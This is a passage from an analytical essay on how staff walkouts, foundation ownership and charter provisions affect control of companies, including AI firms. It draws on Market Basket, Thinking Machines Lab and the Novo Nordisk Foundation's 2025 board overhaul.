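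The directors took a risk by announcing their fear of a walkout in a press release, because employees who had heard nothing about one learned that their colleagues might be planning it. Once the stores had opened as usual for a few days, though, employees could also see that their colleagues hadn't walked out. A failed walkout at a grocery store is harder to hide than a letter nobody signed, because everyone who shops or works there can see that the store is open.

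None of this shows that employees had stopped wanting Demoulas back. Granovetter warned against inferring wishes from outcomes, and a workforce can go from walkout to calm without anyone changing their mind about the boss. Neither dispute gives much support to the idea that predictions of his return helped bring it about. The expectations that mattered were about whether colleagues would stop work and whether the owners would give in.

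### Thinking Machines Lab, January 2026

Mira Murati, whose name came first on OpenAI's staff letter in 2023, later left to found Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company valued at $12 billion by January 2026. On January 14, she announced on X that the company had "parted ways" with Barret Zoph, a co-founder and its chief technology officer. In the same post, she named Soumith Chintala as his successor.

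*OpenAI rehires top talent as Murati’s $12B startup loses co-founders* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement followed in less than an hour. Zoph was returning to OpenAI, as were Luke Metz, another co-founder, and Sam Schoenholz. Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who announced the hires, wrote that they had been "in the works for several weeks" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup*, 2026).

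Murati's wording doesn't make clear whether Zoph resigned or she dismissed him. Simo's suggests that he had been arranging to leave for some time, which could be true even if Murati dismissed him. Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* (2026) reported that Metz and Schoenholz would work under Zoph at OpenAI, so the three were moving at least partly as a team. According to the article, John Schulman, the chief scientist, was the only other key founder still with Murati.

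It is unclear how many more people followed. Fortune (2026) described "a wave of staff defections" that week, but the two announcements named only these three. Neither announcement mentioned a disagreement over the company's direction or a possible sale. Siegler (2026), a technology commentator, guessed that the company might soon raise money or that a larger firm might buy it for its staff, but these guesses about the company's future are not evidence of why anyone left.

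The public record establishes only that Thinking Machines Lab lost staff. Neither company's announcement describes an attempt to remove Murati, so saying she won a contest for control would be misleading. She remained in charge, and she named Chintala immediately, so there was no period when nobody knew who ran the technical work.

The departures still show how leaving differs from threatening to leave. The OpenAI employees who signed the 2023 letter threatened to leave unless the board met their demands. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz already had new jobs, and they made no public demand that Murati could have met to get them back. They also didn't need hundreds of colleagues to join them, because a firm offer from OpenAI protected them whatever other employees did.

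Their exit could still have set off a run of departures. When senior people leave together, those who remain may wonder what the others knew, and whether a job offer from elsewhere will still be open in a month. Siegler thought the story was already a serious problem for recruiting. But such a run would have emptied the company without putting anyone else in charge.

### What makes a walkout effective

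Staff can use a walkout to restore a leader only if they are willing to come back and someone who can reinstate him wants them back badly enough. In 2014, Market Basket's employees wanted their old jobs back under Demoulas. His cousins could end the company's losses by selling to him, which gave him the legal right to run it. People who leave for good can do an organization lasting harm, but its owners can't get them back by bargaining. A walkout is likely to fade, or never start, if the work continues under familiar managers and the majority owners seem prepared to wait.

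How quickly a walkout does damage also depends on the kind of work. Fresh food spoils within days, so a few hundred drivers could hurt Market Basket almost at once. An AI company can keep selling access to a finished model for some time after its researchers walk out, as long as enough engineers stay to run it. Its board might therefore have longer to negotiate than the cousins had, although losing the researchers permanently could do much more damage.

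Three episodes can't prove any of this. The two Market Basket disputes involved the same man and company, but the owners, the directors' preparations, the successors and the position of his lieutenants all changed between them, so nobody can tell how much each change mattered. The third episode may not have been a contest for control. The episodes clearly rule out little except the idea that a workforce that once walked out for a dismissed leader will do it again.

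## Legal designs that keep control from being rushed

The three sisters in the 2025 Market Basket dispute could wait it out because they owned about 61 percent of the company. Some legal designs give a nonprofit a similar advantage. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, pushed out most of the company's board, and within four weeks the foundation's chairman was also chairing the new board.

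### The Novo Nordisk Foundation and its 77 percent

The foundation holds its stake through an investment company, Novo Holdings. According to the company's *Annual Results 2025*, that stake was 28.1 percent of Novo Nordisk's shares but carried 77.3 percent of the votes. A shares have ten votes each and B shares have one, and Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, according to its *The Novo Group*. *The Novo Group* also states that the foundation must keep control. The two percentages imply that A shares make up about 24 percent of the capital.

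By October 2025 Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, had fallen behind its American rival Eli Lilly, and its shares had lost 56 percent in a year. Lars Rebien Sørensen chaired the Novo Nordisk Foundation and had run the drug company from 2000 to 2016. Gronholt-Pedersen (2025) reported that he pushed the board over the summer to name a new chief executive faster. Mike Doustdar took over in August, and Sørensen joined the board as an observer. The directors then proposed adding a few people with new skills, but the foundation wanted to replace far more of the board.

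The board gave way on October 21. Its chair, Helge Lund, cited the foundation's "control of the majority of votes" and called a special shareholder meeting (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Lund, his deputy and five independent directors would not stand for re-election. Only Kasim Kutay, who runs Novo Holdings, and four directors elected by employees stayed. Novo Nordisk announced that shareholders elected Sørensen as chair on November 14, along with three other new directors.

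Some investors protested. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, said it would abstain, according to The Financial Express' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). The fund's 1.79 percent of the shares carried only about 0.6 percent of the votes. If every outside shareholder had voted against Sørensen, he would still have won by 77.3 percent to 22.7.

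In the regime-change model used for bank runs, the foundation's strength, θ, was at least 1, so it would have won even if everyone had opposed it. Lund's board acted on a prediction that it would lose, but the prediction rested on a count of shares, which no leak or rumor could have changed.

The foundation cannot change Novo Nordisk's articles of association alone. According to the company's *Corporate governance*, a change requires two-thirds of both the votes cast and the capital represented. If every share were represented, the foundation would need the support of more than half the capital held by others.

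Novo Nordisk's staff could still have resisted, but they had little reason to. The foundation supported Doustdar, so employees did not have to choose between two bosses, and a drug company keeps its patents when people leave. The case is therefore good evidence that an owner with enough votes can defeat a board, but much weaker evidence about whether a board can dismiss a chief executive whom the staff want to keep.

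### How long foundation-owned companies last

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 other companies a year from 2003 to 2012. They estimated that 30 percent of foundation-owned companies survive past the age of 40, compared with 10 percent of the others. A company that merged or was sold could count as not surviving.

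Part of that gap comes from the way foundations acquire companies. Founders often hand over a business only after it has succeeded, perhaps 30 years after starting it, so companies that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. Even among companies that survived to age 30, 80 percent of the ordinary ones had gone by age 60, compared with 30 percent of the foundation-owned ones. Foundation ownership may not be the cause, since founders who want a company to last may also be the ones who choose a foundation. Foundation-owned companies were not significantly less likely than family-owned ones to close or be taken over in a given year.

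The study also found that managers left foundation-owned companies less often than they left comparable companies, but this difference disappeared after a year of losses. Foundations do not seem to protect managers who perform badly, which is consistent with Sørensen's impatience.

Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, studied 296 listed companies worldwide and found that foundation-owned ones performed at least as well as their peers. They stress that founders do not choose this structure at random, and they do not claim it is better. Foundations helped pay for both studies. The earlier paper did not mention this funding, but Thomsen and colleagues' *Corrigendum* (2019) later disclosed grants from nine foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

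Survival and profit are also the wrong measures for a company whose mission may cost it money. In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg distinguish nonprofits that own a business to fund their charitable work from those that own one to control how it behaves. Novo Nordisk's foundation is mainly the first kind, so it usually wants what other shareholders want. OpenAI's nonprofit was the second kind, although Eldar and Ørberg think the 2025 restructuring moved it toward the first. The Danish figures therefore provide little evidence about whether a nonprofit can hold a company to a mission that its investors dislike.

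American tax law also makes the Danish design hard to copy. A private foundation that keeps more than 20 percent of a business can face a tax of up to 200 percent on its excess holdings. Other kinds of nonprofit face few such limits, but Eldar and Ørberg point out that these nonprofits have few safeguards against outside investors' influence.

### Six provisions, tried and untried

An AI company without a dominant owner would have to combine several provisions to protect itself. Each provision below addresses something that went wrong for OpenAI's board in November 2023.

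| Provision | Closest real example | How far anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent from someone outside the contest | The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring | Tried, and it changed the result |
| A waiting period | Notice of shareholder meetings; Market Basket's suspensions | Tried on owners and executives, not on mass resignations |
| Staff share sales that do not depend on who leads | None known | Only an idea |
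| Funding and computing contracts that survive a change of chief executive | Novo Nordisk's contracts, which survive a takeover | Tried for a different event |
| A successor bound in advance | The candidates that Novo Nordisk's foundation had ready | Tried without a binding contract |
| A prepared statement of reasons | Novo Nordisk, and Market Basket in both disputes | Tried, with mixed results |

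### Outside consent and waiting periods

Requiring an outsider's consent works because the outsider has no reason to join the winning side, as the attorneys general showed when OpenAI wanted to restructure. A charter could also require outside consent to replace directors. In 2023, OpenAI's directors were able to agree to their own departure in a late-night settlement. If a court or an attorney general had needed to approve it, the staff would have been bargaining partly with someone they could not pressure by threatening to resign.

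The drawbacks are delay and dependence on whoever holds the office. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* notes that courts and regulators supervise foundations in many countries but that enforcement varies. A company may also be in conflict with the government whose consent it needs. A commentary published on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, argues that Anthropic resisted the US Department of Defense's demands in February 2026 because of its leaders' conviction, while OpenAI, which had a more elaborate structure, did not visibly resist.

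A waiting period gives people time to check whether a claim is true before they act on it. According to Novo Nordisk, its investors had 24 days between the announcement and the vote, and its annual meetings require three to five weeks' notice. A charter could also delay a chief executive's dismissal, or the departure of any director who resigns under pressure.

An equivalent rule for staff would make resignations take effect after, say, 30 days and let people take them back before then. The delay resembles a bank's suspension of withdrawals. In the threshold model, letting people back out defeated a small false claim but not a larger one, so a waiting period would stop weak bluffs but not a revolt that had already passed its tipping point.

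A waiting period would hurt employees with a good reason to leave at once, such as an order to do something dangerous. It would also be hard to enforce. Courts rarely make people keep working, so a company would have to rely on financial penalties, such as canceling some of an employee's unvested shares for leaving early.

For a board, the main danger of a waiting period is that a dismissed chief executive would use it to organize against the dismissal from inside the company. Market Basket's directors dealt with this by suspending Arthur T. Demoulas 104 days before they dismissed him. The suspension removed his authority at once and gave the directors time to investigate, though his allies kept campaigning for him.

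### Share sales and computing contracts

In 2023 OpenAI's employees stood to lose their share sale if Altman did not return, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds that outside investors were considering marking the company's shares down to zero. A company could require buyers to commit to a price and a date regardless of who is in charge.

Such a promise might be fairly cheap. Suppose a buyer sees a 5 percent chance that the chief executive will leave before the sale closes, and expects the shares to be worth 40 percent less if that happens. The promise then costs the buyer 2 percent of the price on average, or $26,000 when an employee sells $1.3 million of shares.

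But a badly written promise could make a walkout easier. If the buyer in 2023 had been bound to pay whatever happened, OpenAI's staff could have moved to Microsoft and still received the money. The contract should therefore require the buyer to pay only people who still work at the company when the sale closes, with exceptions for those the company has dismissed.

Computing power creates a similar dependence. *Amoral Drift* cites an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. A supply contract could rule out such a cutoff by requiring the supplier to continue service as long as the customer pays its bills and obeys the law. Lenders and investors who have promised money in stages could accept a similar term.

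Novo Nordisk discloses that it has no material contracts that would change or end after a takeover. A takeover is different from the appointment of a new chief executive, but the disclosure shows that a large company can operate without clauses triggered by a change of control. An AI company has less bargaining power because its suppliers are often also its investors, and they would probably charge more to give up the right to end a contract.

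Microsoft's most effective move in November 2023 was to offer jobs to everyone at OpenAI, and even a perfect supply contract would not have prevented it. A clause against hiring a customer's staff might have, but it would restrict employees who had no part in the dispute, and competition authorities are suspicious of such agreements.

### A successor and a set of reasons

OpenAI's board chose Murati as interim chief executive, and by Sunday she was working to reverse the decision that had given her the job. Under a stronger arrangement, the successor would see the evidence before the vote and sign a contract to serve for a fixed term, perhaps six months. The contract would also require the successor to defend the decision publicly or resign at once. Murati might have refused to sign, but the directors would then have learned on Thursday, rather than over the weekend, that she would not support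 them.

The more people know about a planned dismissal, the more likely it is to leak. A successor who has already signed gains if the dismissal goes ahead, which makes them a poor witness against the incumbent. Staff may also refuse to follow a successor whose contract obliges them to take the job.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation had a successor and its reasons ready when the board's announcement came out just before 2 p.m. Danish time on October 21. The company held a call for investors about an hour later. The same day, the foundation named its candidates and explained why it would not wait until the annual meeting in March (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025). Sørensen told analysts that the board had been too slow to see how the American market was changing. On a call with reporters, he called this "a huge failure" (Hipwell and Parker, 2025, *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace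 of change*).

Those reasons concerned sales and strategy, which outsiders could check. Complaints about a chief executive's honesty usually come from colleagues who fear exposure, and a public accusation may lead to a lawsuit. A board could have lawyers verify the main facts beforehand, and it could agree with its witnesses on what it may disclose. Market Basket's board gave reasons in 2014 and still lost, so a good statement probably helps most when undecided employees also have a leader they are willing to work for.

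### What legal scholars propose for AI companies

*Amoral Drift* proposes changing what staff and suppliers want instead of limiting how quickly they can act. One idea is to give employees more shares if the company meets its safety goals over about three years, and fewer if there are accidents. Another is to pay them in cash raised through special bonds. One type would not need repaying if the company met its social goals. Another would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting everyone else's stake.

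The chapter acknowledges serious difficulties. Safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it would have great power over pay. The chapter suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. Some dangers may appear only decades after the shares have been paid out, and few investors may want the bonds. Safety-linked shares also probably would not have saved OpenAI's board in 2023, because the dispute was about Altman's honesty and the sale of shares would have been at risk anyway.

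Eldar and Ørberg (2026) want the law to treat nonprofit owners differently depending on why they own a business. They would allow nonprofits to own businesses fairly freely if the purpose is to earn money. If the purpose is to enforce a social mission, they propose certifying and monitoring the company's social effects. They also think reformers should worry less about a nonprofit's independence from its founders and donors, and more about its independence from investors with a stake in the business. OpenAI's staff also held a stake, so a rule aimed only at investors would miss many of the people who overturned the board's decision.

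According to Hinks (2023), in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’*, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita believes that corporate governance cannot handle a potentially catastrophic risk and that governments will have to step in. Tallarita's own article, *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), draws five lessons and "one dire warning" from the OpenAI dispute. *Amoral Drift* likewise concludes that citizens who take the danger seriously should not leave it to private arrangements. If these views are right, the provisions can at best give a regulator time to act, which makes outside consent the most useful of them.

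### The entrenchment objection

Every provision that protects a careful board also protects a mistaken or selfish one. A waiting period gives a foolish board time to outlast its critics, and a supply contract keeps the servers running for whoever holds the passwords. A successor contractually committed in advance to take over may be a friend of a director who wants control. OpenAI's staff could not have known in November 2023 which kind of board such provisions would have protected.

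The objection is especially strong for nonprofits because they lack the usual means of correcting a bad board. Schröder and Thomsen summarize the standard economic argument. Nobody owns the profits, so nobody personally loses money when the board performs badly. Directors typically choose their own successors, and no outsider can buy the company to replace them. A staff revolt may be the only check left on the board, and these provisions are meant to weaken it.

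Fried and Reiter apply this criticism to AI, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from investors who want profit and then let "self-appointed" guardians decide how much of it to give up. According to the abstract of their paper on LexBlog, only the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had tried this before, when Unilever owned it. They judge that its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. One failure is thin evidence about AI companies, but it shows that a mission can fail even when its guardians are protected.

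Novo Nordisk is another example. Sørensen blamed the old board for reacting too slowly, but the foundation had controlled the votes throughout, and he had chaired it since 2018. The foundation could replace the company's directors for their mistakes, but outside shareholders could not replace the foundation's directors. After the November vote, only two of the five directors elected by shareholders counted as independent. BioSpace reported that Novo Holdings' assets fell by 34 percent in 2025, mostly because Novo Nordisk lost value. Much of that drop came before Sørensen took over, so it can't be used to judge him, but it shows how much a foundation can lose when it must keep control of one company.

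Majken Schultz, who chairs the Danish foundation that controls the brewer Carlsberg, said the case had confirmed that her foundation should go in the opposite direction (Kongskov, 2026, *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*). She thought a foundation with "red lines" should make sure the company understands them, which might prevent some contests from starting.

Whether protecting board decisions is worthwhile depends partly on how often boards are right. If a good dismissal does as much good as a bad one does harm, protecting dismissals is worthwhile when boards are right more than half the time. If a bad one does three times as much harm, boards must be right more than 75 percent of the time. Nobody has enough cases to estimate how often AI company boards are right, or how the harm of a bad dismissal compares with the good of a good one. The case for protection is stronger when a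 decision is easy to undo. A board that wrongly delays a model's release can release it a month later, but a board that wrongly dismisses a chief executive may not be able to reassemble the company.

### Removal for cause, outside review and expiry dates

Defenders of protected boards have several replies, but each answers only part of the objection. A charter could let a court remove directors for cause, meaning serious misconduct such as dishonesty or self-dealing. But the court could not remove directors who were honest but mistaken. OpenAI's directors badly mishandled the dismissal, yet a court might well have found that they acted in good faith.

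Outside review can cover mistakes as well, provided that someone has the right and a reason to ask for it. *Amoral Drift* finds a gap here in Anthropic's trust. According to the company's lawyers, Anthropic itself and groups of long-standing stockholders with enough shares can sue the trustees. Stockholders might sue a trustee who damaged the company, but would be unlikely to sue one who allowed a profitable but unsafe product. The chapter predates the sale of shares to the public, and Anthropic may have changed the terms since. Giving an attorney general the same right to sue would help close the gap.

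An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, but it can also weaken the people it applies to. *Amoral Drift* cites research suggesting that foundation-owned companies do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves almost as owners, and says Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to do so on one-year terms. Longer, staggered terms might be a reasonable compromise, since no single dispute could then decide every seat.

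The foundation said it intended Sørensen to serve as chair for two to three years and to find his own replacement. Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen reported that the head of the Danish Shareholders' Association wanted an independent chair within 18 months. Shareholders reelected Sørensen and added three new directors at the annual meeting in March 2026, according to Novo Nordisk. The foundation has stated only an intention, and with 77.3 percent of the votes it can keep him as long as it likes.
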